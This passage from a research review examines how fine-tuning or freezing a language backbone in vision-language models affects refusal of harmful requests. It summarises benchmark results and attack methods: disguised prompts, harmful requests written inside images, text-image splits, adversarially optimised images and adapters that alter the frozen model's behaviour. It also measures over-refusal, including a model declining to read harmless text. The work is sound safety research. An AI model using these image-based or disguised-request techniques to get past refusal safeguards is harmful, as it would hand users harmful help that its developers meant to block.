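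Meta also trained the vision adapter on people's preferences between answers, and the announcement mentions extra safety data. As long as the language weights stay fixed and the software skips the adapter for text, this later training can change the model's behaviour only on requests with images. A developer can make the released model text-only again by deleting the cross-attention layers.

Meta's claim therefore follows from the design, and its announcement does not include a before-and-after test of refusal. Dai and colleagues list a change of exactly zero for two Llama 3 vision models on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. But Meta had not released those models when Dai and colleagues wrote their paper, so they probably inferred the zeros from the design instead of measuring them. A builder who wants direct evidence can send the same tokens to the text model and the vision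 model and compare the output probabilities. This takes little effort and would reveal a wrong template or an adapter left running.

### What fine-tuning did to Vicuna

Fine-tuning changes the backbone's weights, so it may not respond to text as the original model did, and researchers have to measure how much refusal survives. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) sent the same text, without any image, to LLaVA-1.5 and to its original backbone, Vicuna. They also compared MiniGPT-v2, a successor to MiniGPT-4, with its original backbone, Llama 2 Chat, which the developers of MiniGPT-v2 had trained with LoRA.

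The researchers sent 500 harmful instructions from a test called AdvBench, both in plain form and disguised with added wording meant to get past refusal. They also used 200 questions from XSTest that a model should refuse and 250 safe ones that only sound alarming. In the main results, a reply counts as an answer if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is always better.

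| Model | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | XSTest unsafe questions answered | XSTest safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vicuna 7B** | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, full fine-tuning | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.5 | 8.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, LoRA | 10.62 | 82.31 | 31.0 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, full, cleaned data | 5.77 | 73.27 | 22.5 | 16.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, LoRA, cleaned data | 5.96 | 75.96 | 21.5 | 12.0 |
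| **Vicuna 13B** | 0.38 | 49.81 | 5.5 | 24.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, full fine-tuning | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, LoRA | 4.42 | 82.69 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, full, cleaned data | 1.73 | 63.46 | 6.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, LoRA, cleaned data | 0.96 | 63.27 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| **Llama 2 Chat 7B** | 0.00 | 7.50 | 3.0 | 31.6 |
| MiniGPT-v2, LoRA | 19.04 | 22.50 | 16.5 | 11.2 |

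The bold rows show the original chat models. Their scores are also the text-only scores a vision-language model would have if its builder used one of them as a frozen backbone and met the conditions above.

Full fine-tuning roughly doubled the share of plain harmful requests that the 7-billion-parameter model answered, from 3.28 to 6.45 percent, or about 16 more answers in 500. The damage was greater on the XSTest questions, which are also undisguised. Vicuna answered 19 of the 200 unsafe questions, and LLaVA-1.5 answered 53. For the larger model the count rose from 11 to 20, a difference small enough that chance might explain a good part of it.

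#### Less refusal of everything

LLaVA-1.5 also refused fewer of the safe questions. One simple way to separate a general loss of caution from a loss of judgement is to subtract one refusal rate from the other:

$$\text{separation} = \text{share of unsafe questions refused} - \text{share of safe questions refused}$$

Vicuna 7B refused 90.5 percent of the unsafe questions and 26.0 percent of the safe ones, a gap of 64.5 points. The fully fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 refused 73.5 percent and 8.8 percent, a gap of 64.7 points. The gap rose from 69.7 to 75.2 points with the 13-billion-parameter models, and from 65.4 to 72.3 points between Llama 2 Chat and MiniGPT-v2. Among the models trained on the original data, the gap fell only for the 7-billion-parameter LoRA model, to 57.0 points.

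By this measure, most of the fine-tuned models could still tell safe questions from unsafe ones about as well as before, but they had become more likely to answer both. That helps someone asking how to kill a Python process, but the general shift doesn't make the 34 extra answers to unsafe questions any less harmful. The measure is also limited because it gives a harmful answer and a needless refusal the same weight, and because it depends on one set of questions and on counting phrases.

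#### Does removing harmful training data help?

Zong and colleagues suspected that harmful examples in the training data caused some of the damage. LLaVA-1.5's data include text conversations that users had shared online and material written by language models. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged 247 examples, which included abusive comments about religions, references to drug abuse and prompts designed to defeat refusal. These are a tiny fraction of the several hundred thousand training examples, though the classifier probably missed others.

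When the researchers removed the flagged examples and retrained the models, refusal recovered only partly. In the fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, the rise on plain requests shrank from 3.17 to 2.49 points and the rise on unsafe XSTest questions from 17 to 13, so about three quarters of the loss remained. Either the classifier missed a good deal of harmful material, or ordinary image-text training weakens refusal by itself, as training on harmless text does.

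### A stricter test with Llama 2 Chat

To decide between these explanations, Lee and colleagues filtered their data more thoroughly. They used a newer version of Llama Guard to check both the questions and the answers in LLaVA's two training sets, and a separate detector to remove unsafe images. They then used the remaining data to train every weight of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which initially refused more requests than Vicuna.

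After training on filtered data, the model complied with far more unsafe requests. The attack success rate rose from 6.5 to 26.2 percent on SorryBench, a broad collection of unsafe requests, and from 10.9 to 58.1 percent on WildJailbreak, which draws on tricks that real users have tried. Because a safety classifier judged the replies, vague answers should not have inflated these figures. Lee and colleagues conclude that the training process itself weakens safety, even with safe data. The filter may have missed some unsafe material, but it would have to have missed a great deal to explain the 47-point rise on WildJailbreak.

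Their published average rises from 10.4 to 54.4 percent, while the plain mean of the two tests rises from 8.7 to about 42 percent. The published average evidently gives WildJailbreak far more weight, presumably because it has more requests, so it mostly reflects results on disguised requests.

Over-refusal also fell, from 68.0 to 19.6 percent of XSTest's safe questions, so, as with LLaVA-1.5, some of the refusals the model lost were needless. Lee and colleagues do not give results for XSTest's unsafe questions, so we cannot calculate the same separation score for their model.

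The baseline is uncertain. Zong and colleagues ran what should be the same test on the same chat model and found that it refused only 31.6 percent of the safe questions. Different system prompts or lists of refusal phrases could explain the gap. Because the setting can matter this much even when the weights are unchanged, a builder should measure the backbone and the finished model in exactly the same way.

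#### Changes inside the model

Lee and colleagues also compared the two models' internal states on harmful questions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusal, and around 0.2 in the deepest layers. As training went on, the similarity gradually declined and the attack success rate rose. With a frozen backbone, the similarity would be 1 at every layer, because the same weights would process the same text.

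The deepest layers changed most, but keeping them fixed did not prevent the loss of refusal. Keeping the middle layers fixed reduced it. Low similarity in a layer therefore does not prove that the layer is responsible for the loss.

#### Ability is a poor guide to refusal

Lee and colleagues report that Llama 2 Chat largely kept its other text abilities through the training, so a builder who checked only those would have missed the collapse in refusal. Other models lost some text ability. Zong and colleagues found that the combined score on a knowledge test and an instruction-following test fell from 55.5 for Vicuna 7B to 49.0 for LLaVA-1.5. Dai and colleagues report drops of 6 to 7 points on text tests for three large open models from other developers.

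Fine-tuning can also raise text scores. The NVIDIA team mixed carefully chosen text conversations and a lot of mathematics into the image training, and the average text score of its main 72-billion-parameter model rose from 79.8 to 84.1. Most of the gain came from one mathematics test, where the score rose from 59.7 to 73.1, while general knowledge hardly changed. The training changed the model, however, and these tests don't measure how that affected its refusals.

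### Is LoRA safer than full fine-tuning?

In LLaVA-1.5, LoRA damaged refusal more than full fine-tuning did, even though it trains far fewer weights. With the original training data, the LoRA version answered more harmful requests than the fully fine-tuned version at both model sizes and on all three tests. At 7 billion parameters, for instance, the LoRA version answered 10.62 percent of the plain requests, compared with 6.45 percent for the fully fine-tuned version.

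Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from small amounts of data and so picked up more from the few harmful examples. Their retraining supports this, because removing the flagged examples left the two methods almost level on plain requests at the smaller size, at 5.77 percent for full fine-tuning and 5.96 percent for LoRA. The 13-billion-parameter results are mixed. LoRA did slightly better on plain requests, by about four in 500, and worse on the unsafe XSTest questions, by about eight in 200.

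Text-only research suggests the opposite. Guo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most of a Llama model's refusal, while LoRA left it intact. With 5,000 examples, LoRA caused serious damage. These studies differ in the amount of data, the learning rate and the presence of harmful examples, and any of these could reverse the ranking of the two methods. MiniGPT-v2 lost more refusal on plain requests than any LLaVA-1.5 model, but it adds little to the comparison because its backbone and training data were also different.

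The rank of the added matrices also matters, since a higher rank gives training more weights to change. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) varied the rank from 8 to 256 in Gemma 3 4B, a small vision-language model from Google. They applied LoRA to both the vision and the language layers and trained on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers.

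They then asked 150 ordinary text questions on unrelated subjects. A second model scored each reply from 0 for harmless to 100 for severely misaligned, and the researchers kept the worst of three replies to each question. The average score was 1.19 at rank 8 and 41.19 at rank 128. The rest of the setup was the same, so the extra capacity at rank 128 appears to have let the harmful behaviour spread much further beyond the subject of the training data.

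This experiment differs from ordinary visual training in that the data were harmful by design and the test questions were innocent. Because the questions were innocent, the scores measure unprompted bad behaviour and cannot be read as refusal rates. Rank may matter less when the data are harmless. Still, the low-rank result suggests that testing only with text can miss bad behaviour. At rank 8 the model seemed almost unaffected on text questions but scored 39.12 on questions with images. Gulati and Raval give the same figure, with the same margin of error, for a model trained on data that were only 10 percent harmful, so one of the two may be a mistake, but the gap between text and images appeared at every rank.

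### Why the loss looks small on plain requests and large on disguised ones

In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, full fine-tuning raised the rate of compliance by 1.74 points on plain AdvBench requests and by 24.42 points on disguised ones. A builder who tested only the plain requests could easily conclude that the model had kept nearly all of Vicuna's refusal. In Llama 2 Chat, Lee and colleagues found a rise of 19.7 points on SorryBench and 47.2 points on WildJailbreak.

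Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*. They compared three vision-language models with their backbones: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat. They gave each model 40 harmful questions in plain form and 160 disguised versions of them. They then read all 1,800 replies and labelled each as a refusal, neutral, harmful or not applicable, which avoids the main weakness of a phrase search.

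All three vision-language models gave more harmful replies than their backbones. LLaVA-1.5's share of harmful replies was 6 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on plain questions and 27.5 points higher on disguised ones. The sample is small, and a 6-point difference across 40 questions is only two or three replies. The labellers' agreement on a subset of 100 replies was moderate, at 0.674 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

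A larger problem is that these figures are not text-only results. Pantazopoulos and colleagues gave the vision-language models either a relevant photograph or a white image with every question, and treated the white image as a substitute for text alone. Their comparison therefore mixes the effect of training the backbone with the effect of adding image tokens. The white image was hardly neutral, since it led to more harmful replies than the photograph did on disguised questions. The result agrees in direction with the properly text-only tests, but its size cannot be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

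#### A question of margins

One likely explanation is that plain requests start further from the point at which the model changes its mind. Let the margin of a request be

$$m(q) = s_{\text{refuse}}(q) - s_{\text{answer}}(q),$$

where the two scores stand for the strength of the model's leanings towards refusing and towards answering. The model refuses if the margin is above zero. If fine-tuning lowers every margin by an amount $\delta$, the only replies that change are those whose margin lay between zero and $\delta$.

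In an invented example, the margins of plain requests are spread evenly from 2 to 12 and those of disguised requests from −3 to 7. The original model refuses every plain request and answers 30 percent of the disguised ones. After training lowers every margin by 3, the model answers 10 percent of the plain requests and 60 percent of the disguised ones. Its tendency to refuse has weakened equally for both, but many more of the disguised requests started with margins between 0 and 3.

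This fits what Guo and colleagues saw inside their text-only models, where harmless training left the leaning towards refusal in place but strengthened the leaning towards an answer. It also means that a small rise on plain requests can reflect a substantial change. Vicuna 13B's rate on plain requests looks reassuring mainly because it started near zero, but it rose more than fivefold, from 0.38 to 2.12 percent, while its rate on disguised requests rose by only about half.

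A low starting point does not fully explain how much refusal survives. Llama 2 Chat began with similar rates on SorryBench and WildJailbreak, 6.5 and 10.9 percent, but lost far more refusal on WildJailbreak. Perhaps its safety training had made it only barely refuse many disguised requests. Pantazopoulos and colleagues propose that handling adversarial prompts is like a separate task that the model forgets when it learns a new modality. These explanations could both be true, but it is unclear how much each contributes because none of these studies directly measured how close the model was to answering the requests it refused.

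MiniGPT-v2 is an exception. It answered plain requests at a rate 19 points higher than Llama 2 Chat, and disguised ones at a rate 15 points higher. Even so, it answered only 22.5 percent of the disguised requests, while the original Vicuna 7B answered 69.42 percent. On disguised text requests, the choice of backbone therefore mattered more here than the choice to freeze it. A builder who froze Vicuna would preserve all of its text refusal, but the model would still be much easier to trick than a fine-tuned descendant of Llama 2 Chat.

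### Do newer models lose as much?

The clearest before-and-after figures come from Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, both released in 2023. More recent vision-language models can refuse reliably on text even though their developers trained the backbone. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Qwen3-VL refused 85.6 percent of harmful text requests at 2 billion parameters, 97.0 percent at 8 billion and 97.8 percent at 32 billion. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7 percent.

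Visual training may have weakened refusal even if the finished model has a high refusal rate. The developers may have repaired the damage with later safety training, or the backbone may have started with even stronger refusal. Distinguishing these cases requires the text backbone's refusal rate on the same requests, with the same template and scoring, and ideally a measurement taken between the visual training and any later safety training. It also requires a matching set of harmless questions, because a model that refuses 97.8 percent of harmful requests may also refuse many harmless ones.

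## Does a frozen model still refuse when an image comes with the request?

A frozen language model can refuse a harmful question in text but answer it when part of the question is put in an image. It is unclear whether frozen systems do this more or less often than fine-tuned ones, because published tests disagree and the models tested differ in many ways besides freezing.

Suppose a user wants to forge a landlord's signature. They could ask for help in words and attach an unrelated photograph of a beach. They could attach a photograph of the signature and ask only how to write like this. Or they could write the whole request on paper, photograph it and ask the model to do what the note says.

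In the beach example, the backbone receives the same incriminating words as before, plus unfamiliar image tokens. In the signature example, the words alone give it no reason to refuse. In the note example, the model must read the image before it can either refuse or help, so a model that reads images poorly may look safe.

### A harmful request with a harmless picture

Zong and colleagues compared ten vision-language models on VLGuard, a test they built from 1,000 images. Of these, 558 are harmless, but each comes with a harmful request about the picture, such as one for personal details of the people shown. The other 442 images are themselves harmful, such as hateful memes. The researchers searched each response for refusal phrases to decide whether the model had refused.

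All ten models answered between 62 and 99 percent of the harmful requests about harmless pictures. The table shows five of them, with all figures in percentages. The last column gives the share of harmless questions on which a judge preferred the model's reply to GPT-4V's, as a rough measure of helpfulness.

| Model | Backbone | Harmful requests about harmless pictures answered | Requests about harmful pictures answered | Helpfulness |
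|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | Vicuna 1.1, frozen | 92.5 | 92.5 | 9.9 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | Vicuna 1.1, frozen | 96.4 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Vicuna 1.5, full fine-tuning | 87.5 | 72.6 | 18.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Vicuna 1.5, full fine-tuning | 80.7 | 55.9 | 21.5 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Llama 2 Chat 7B, LoRA | 88.2 | 87.3 | 12.2 |

In *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the frozen system, InstructBLIP, looks the safest of the three, whereas on the figures above it looks the least safe. *HarmBench* used 110 harmful requests that refer to an image, such as one to identify a photographed lock and suggest tools for picking it. InstructBLIP complied with 22.7 percent, Qwen-VL-Chat with 46.4 percent and LLaVA-1.5 with 69.1 percent. The paper also notes that all three refuse direct requests for egregious things, even though their developers took no specific safety measures,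 so those refusals do not count in favour of freezing.

The scoring rules probably explain much of the conflict. HarmBench's classifier counts an attack as successful only if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing. Its instructions exclude vague or very short replies, which a phrase search like VLGuard's would count as successful attacks. A model that gives brief, unhelpful answers would therefore do badly on VLGuard and well on HarmBench. InstructBLIP may be such a model, since its helpfulness score is low, but someone would have to read its replies to confirm this.

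Mazeika and colleagues tested several scoring methods on random harmless paragraphs, none of which should count as a successful attack. The phrase search used with AdvBench classified only 28.2 percent of them correctly, compared with 98.0 percent for their own classifier. They also found that the maximum reply length can change a phrase-search result by up to 30 percent. Zong and colleagues stopped each reply at 256 tokens, while HarmBench allows 512.

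These comparisons would not isolate the effect of freezing even with a perfect scoring method. InstructBLIP's Vicuna 1.1 derives from the first LLaMA, and LLaVA-1.5's Vicuna 1.5 derives from Llama 2, so the two backbones may have refused at different rates before anyone attached an image encoder. The HarmBench description of InstructBLIP does not name its backbone. Different prompt formats could also have affected how often each model refused.

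The type of request matters too. In the text-only part of HarmBench, Vicuna 13B complied with 13.5 percent of standalone harmful requests but 43.0 percent of those that came with a background passage. A request about a picture also comes with material to work on, so some of the compliance that people attribute to images may come from the request being about something specific.

Neither test includes a truly unrelated picture like the beach. Blank images come closer, but the blank-image tests described earlier used models with fine-tuned backbones. Images optimised to defeat refusal can also work against frozen backbones. In HarmBench, these images raised InstructBLIP's rate from 23 to 65 percent. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists such images among the general threats to vision-language systems.

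### Harmful meaning in the picture

The clearest evidence about a frozen backbone comes from *MM-SafetyBench* (2023), which includes tests of MiniGPT-4 on harmful questions with and without images. In its standard form, MiniGPT-4 has a frozen Vicuna. The questions came as text alone, with a generated picture, with an image of the key phrase in writing, or with both the picture and the writing. In the versions with writing, the text prompt names an action and the image supplies its object, so the prompt by itself is harmless. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for four types of harm.

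| Type of harm | Text only | Generated picture | Key phrase in writing | Picture and writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 0 | 6.2 | 11.3 | 17.5 |
| Hate speech | 0 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 12.9 |
| Malware | 0 | 2.3 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
| Physical harm | 2.1 | 15.3 | 30.6 | 27.1 |

The percentages are consistent with sets of 97, 163, 44 and 144 questions. If those sizes are right, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3 of the 448 questions as text alone, 38 with a generated picture, 78 with an image of the key phrase written out, and 87 with both. Some differences in the table are very small. For malware, the gap between 27.3 and 22.7 percent is two answers.

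The weights were the same in every column, so training damage to the backbone cannot explain the rise from 3 harmful answers to 87. The cause must be the new input, either the image tokens or the wording of the question, which changed along with the image. This is also a fairer test than comparing InstructBLIP with LLaVA, because the chat model and its safety training stayed the same.

*MM-SafetyBench* reports that generated pictures weakened MiniGPT-4, whose language model is frozen, more than they weakened the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5. But the two models also differ in their connectors and training data, so this comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning is better or worse than freezing. Even when the image combined a picture with writing, MiniGPT-4 gave no harmful answer to about four fifths of the questions. It may have refused them or failed to understand them.

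A different problem with VLGuard's harmful pictures is that some of the expected refusals are debatable. In one example, the picture contains a home remedy for ringing in the ears, the user asks the model to follow the advice, and the correct response under the benchmark is to decline. A model that describes the remedy fails, as does a model that helps with a hateful meme. InstructBLIP's failure rates of 92.5 and 98.6 percent therefore show that it rarely declined, but they don't show that it gave dangerous help nearly every time.

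#### Does refusal learned from text carry over?

Freezing preserves the refusal that the backbone learned from text, so it matters how far that refusal extends to requests with images. Zong and colleagues tested this by further training the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on text-only safety data, mixed with some of its ordinary image data. They compared the share of requests it answered before and after this training.

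| Test | Before | After text-only safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests in text (AdvBench) | 6.5% | 0% |
| Harmful requests about harmless pictures (VLGuard) | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| Requests about harmful pictures (VLGuard) | 72.6% | 56.6% |
| Harmful requests written in an image (FigStep) | 90.4% | 87.0% |

The training eliminated harmful answers to the plain text requests but barely improved the results on two of the three image tests. The model's backbone was fine-tuned, so the result does not directly measure a frozen one. It still shows that a model can score perfectly on plain text, which is the most that freezing can preserve, and refuse very little once images are involved.

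MiniGPT-v2 answered 19 percent of harmful text-only requests but 88 percent of VLGuard's harmful requests about harmless pictures. The two sets of requests differ in severity, which accounts for some of the gap.

### A harmful request written in the picture

Published compliance rates for requests written in an image vary widely, so a single figure means little. On FigStep, a set of 500 harmful questions turned into images of text, Zong and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 90.4 percent as measured by a phrase search and 88.8 percent as measured by Llama Guard. In HarmBench, LLaVA-1.5 complied with only 4.3 percent of requests written on an empty image and 15.5 percent of those written on a related picture. The two tests used different layouts, requests and scoring.

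InstructBLIP's rates in the same HarmBench tests were 5.3 and 1.8 percent. Taken alone, they suggest that a frozen backbone refuses written requests very well. The other results from HarmBench make poor reading a more likely explanation. When the researchers moved the image-related requests from the text into the picture, the compliance rate fell in all three open models and rose slightly in GPT-4V:

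| Model | Request in text | Same request written on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 22.7% | 1.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 46.4% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4V | 16.4% | 20.0% |

The three models with no specific safety training probably complied less when requests were harder to see because they often could not read them. Without that training, they are unlikely to have become much more careful. GPT-4V complied with only 0.5 percent of requests shown on an empty image, presumably because it read them and refused. InstructBLIP complied with only 5.3 percent, but this may be because it often could not read them.

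Zong and colleagues also ran FigStep on their LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, the closest thing to a controlled comparison of training methods on images. As measured with Llama Guard, the fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 88.8 percent of the written requests and the LoRA version to 83.5 percent. At 13 billion parameters, the figures were 88.1 and 87.2 percent. After the researchers removed the flagged harmful examples from the training data, all four rates fell to between 71 and 76 percent.

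LoRA had damaged refusal of text requests more than full fine-tuning did, but that difference disappears here because both methods score so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish them. Cleaner data helped by about 15 to 16 points with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at 13 billion parameters, and by about 8 points with LoRA at the smaller size. The test included no frozen version, so the results don't show whether Vicuna would have answered most of these requests with its weights frozen.

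### Llama 3.2 Vision often misses the point

Llama 3.2 Vision should be a stronger test of freezing than InstructBLIP because its backbone had thorough refusal training. *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) compared it with three models whose developers trained the backbone. GPT-4o-mini sorted each reply by whether the model refused at least in part, failed to engage with the request, or answered it.

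The tests used four sets of requests. The AdvBench set includes images altered to provoke harmful answers. FigStep presents the request as text written inside the image, and MM-SafetyBench divides it between text and image. SIUO combines a text and a picture that are each harmless alone. Each cell in the table below gives the percentages of requests refused, off target and answered, in that order. Some cells add up to 101 because of rounding.

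| Requests | Llama 3.2 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen 2.5 VL | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 58 / 33 / 9 | 75 / 6 / 19 | 98 / 0 / 2 | 98 / 0 / 2 |
| FigStep | 12 / 84 / 4 | 50 / 2 / 48 | 40 / 0 / 60 | 76 / 2 / 22 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 11 / 86 / 3 | 23 / 15 / 63 | 28 / 1 / 72 | 26 / 0 / 75 |
| SIUO | 8 / 89 / 3 | 23 / 25 / 52 | 17 / 2 / 81 | 16 / 2 / 83 |

Llama 3.2 Vision refused only 20 percent of the requests overall. It fully answered 4 percent, far fewer than the other models, and the remaining 76 percent of its replies were off target. An ordinary attack success rate would rank it as clearly the safest model, despite its low refusal rate.

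Ren and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 Vision often refused because it mistook a request for an attempt to identify a person, even when they asked what text an image contained. They classify "I cannot provide personal identity" as a failure to engage, but a phrase search would count it as a refusal. The model's refusal rate ranges from 20 to 96 percent, depending on how one classifies such replies.

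A misplaced refusal prevents harm, but it also stops the model from reading a harmless sign, so it is weak evidence that the backbone recognised danger in the picture. Freezing may not be the cause of the low harm rate either, because Meta gave the adapter its own safety training. LLaVA-1.5, Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL 2.5 all have different backbones, so a closer comparison would use a fine-tuned model built on Llama 3.1 with similar safety data.

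The choice of requests also inflates the other models' attack success rates. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench include legal, financial and medical questions, such as how to treat high blood pressure, and count refusal as the correct response. Many commercial developers would want their models to answer these questions with a warning. The rates fell when Ren and colleagues excluded such questions.

### Reading safety together with sight

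In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that safety scores are hard to interpret without a measure of what the model can do. They fine-tuned four text-only models on five harmless datasets, then asked 1,840 harmful questions. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model often replied with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

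Lack of ability therefore made that model look dangerous, whereas poor sight probably made InstructBLIP look safe in HarmBench. The direction of the error depends on what the judge does with a reply that makes no sense. For images, the remedy is to find out how often the model understood the request:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{harmful answers to requests that the model understood}}{\text{requests that the model understood}}$$

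In an invented example, a frozen model and a fine-tuned model each receive 100 photographs of notes that contain harmful requests. The frozen model can read 20 of the notes and gives harmful answers to 10. The fine-tuned model can read 90 and gives harmful answers to 27. The frozen model looks safer by the ordinary rate, which counts all 100 notes (10 percent against 27 percent). It looks less safe by the adjusted rate, which counts only the notes each model can read (50 percent against 30 percent).

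Asking a model to copy out the words in an image is too strict a test of whether it understands them. In Ren and colleagues' study, LLaVA-1.5 could not accurately report the text in FigStep images, yet it fully answered 48 percent of the requests in them. A better test is to put harmless requests in the same layout and count how many the model carries out. This also detects over-refusal, so it would have revealed Llama 3.2 Vision's tendency to decline to read text.

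### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of freezing, a researcher would train three versions of one chat model whose refusal rate on text is known. All three would use the same vision encoder, projector design, chat template and image-text data, with no harmful examples in the data. The language model would stay frozen in the first version, be trained with LoRA in the second, and be fully fine-tuned in the third.

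Each version would then receive the same harmful requests in four forms: as text alone, as text with an unrelated photograph, split between text and picture, and as text inside the picture. Harmless requests in the same forms would measure over-refusal and understanding. The task must also stay constant, because in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) a model refused 78.0 percent of harmful requests put as questions but only 9.7 percent when it had to locate something.

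If $A_t(c)$ is the attack success rate of the version with training method $t$ on requests in form $c$, the extra harm from the image is

$$\Delta_t(c) = A_t(c) - A_t(\text{text}).$$

For the frozen version, $A_t(\text{text})$ is the original chat model's rate. Suppose the frozen version answers 5 percent of the requests as text and 45 percent as written notes, while the fully fine-tuned version answers 25 and 50 percent. The fully fine-tuned version is worse in both formats, but the image adds 40 points to the frozen version's rate and only 25 to the other's. Freezing's advantage would then shrink from 20 points with text to 5 points with images.

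The frozen version will probably be worse at interpreting images, so the researcher should also compare versions at points in training where they carry out the same share of the harmless written requests. Using more requests would also make the measured rates more precise. For a rate of 50 percent, the standard error is about 4.8 percentage points with HarmBench's 110 requests and 2.2 with 500.

None of the studies discussed so far ran this experiment. Zong and colleagues came closest but did not train a version with a frozen language model, and Gulati and Raval did not measure refusal. Training LLaVA-1.5 with its language model frozen, using the existing cleaned data, and testing it on VLGuard and FigStep would fill much of this gap with modest resources.

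## How can behaviour change when the weights do not?

A frozen backbone is a fixed function, but a new input can still produce quite different output probabilities. This is how MiniGPT-4 could go from 3 harmful answers to 87 while its language weights stayed the same.

The change begins in the attention layers. When a token near the end of the input collects information, each attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from the positions so far, with weights that add up to 1. Let $o_{\text{text}}$ be the average when the input is only text. If image tokens take a share $\lambda$ of the weight, and their own weighted average is $u$, the head's output becomes

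$$o = (1-\lambda)\,o_{\text{text}} + \lambda u.$$

In a single attention head, the image reduces the text's contribution and adds its own. This description is exact as long as the text vectors and their relative weights stay the same. In an invented example, the text pushes the output 2 units towards refusal, the image pushes 1 unit towards answering, and the model refuses if the total is above 1.3. If the image takes 30 percent of the attention, the total is $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 1 = 1.1$, and the model answers. A real model combines many heads over dozens of layers, so an image can push it towards refusal or towards answering.

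### The projector's output as a learned prompt

Typed text can reach the model only as vectors from the embedding table, whereas a projector can produce any vector in the same space. In GLM-5.2, a very large text-only model with a small trained adapter, image tokens were about as close to word embeddings as random vectors were, by cosine similarity. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* reports an average similarity to the nearest word embedding of 0.059 for image tokens and 0.057 for random vectors of the same length.

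The image tokens still carried usable information. A simple classifier that received only the adapter's output could separate object patches from background patches almost perfectly, and the frozen model's 78 layers added very little to its accuracy. In GLM-5.2, adding a direction associated with "cat" to the vectors at the image positions of a dog photograph raised the model's score for "cat" above its score for "dog" in at least 22 of 24 tests. Adding the same direction at the words of the question did not change any answers. The edits at image positions hardly affected three smaller Qwen3 models.

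A projector can also send a message that has nothing to do with the picture. Its output for an image $x$ can be split into two parts,

$$Z(x) = \bar{Z} + \big(Z(x) - \bar{Z}\big),$$

where $\bar{Z}$ is the average output over all images. The average part is the same for every photograph, so it works like the fixed vectors of prefix tuning. If all the training answers share some feature, such as being short, the projector can reduce its loss by putting a signal for that feature into $\bar{Z}$. This would explain how seven minutes of extra training on one linear layer changed the way MiniGPT-4's frozen Vicuna wrote.

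### A projector that switched off reasoning

The clearest example comes from the same work on GLM-5.2, a model that writes out its reasoning in a marked block before it answers. The researchers trained the adapter on conversations in which that block was always empty, and the frozen model largely stopped reasoning about images. They then trained the adapter on mathematics problems shown as pictures, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them. The model began to reason again, although only the adapter had changed.

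The published measurements come from four smaller Qwen3 models with similar adapters and training. After the first stage, the researchers turned on the models' reasoning mode and gave them a standard set of questions about images. The share of replies that contained any reasoning was 19 percent at 4 billion parameters, 26 percent at 8 billion, 81 percent at 14 billion and 62 percent at 32 billion. The two larger models were more likely to follow the written setting despite the adapter's influence. In the second stage, replies without reasoning earned no reward, so the training directly encouraged the models to reason again.

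Here only the behaviour on images changed, while the weights and the behaviour on text stayed the same. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* compares behaviour taught through an adapter to a prompt instruction, which a stronger prompt can override.

This result is about reasoning, and the work does not test refusal. A projector could plausibly weaken refusal in the same way, because a model usually commits to refusing at the start of its reply, just as it does to reasoning. Ordinary image captions also never contain refusals, so training favours image tokens that lead the model to answer. However, Qwen3 has a built-in text command for switching its reasoning on or off, so the adapter may only have had to imitate an existing control. Refusal has no such command, and developers train chat models to resist prompts that try to disable it.

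### How far apart are images and text inside the model?

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* also measures how the gap between image and text tokens narrows inside GLM-5.2. The cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token was 0.02 when they entered the model, 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77. Even at the last layer, the two groups remained largely separable. A high similarity between averages doesn't mean that an image of a weapon has the same effect on the model as the word "weapon".

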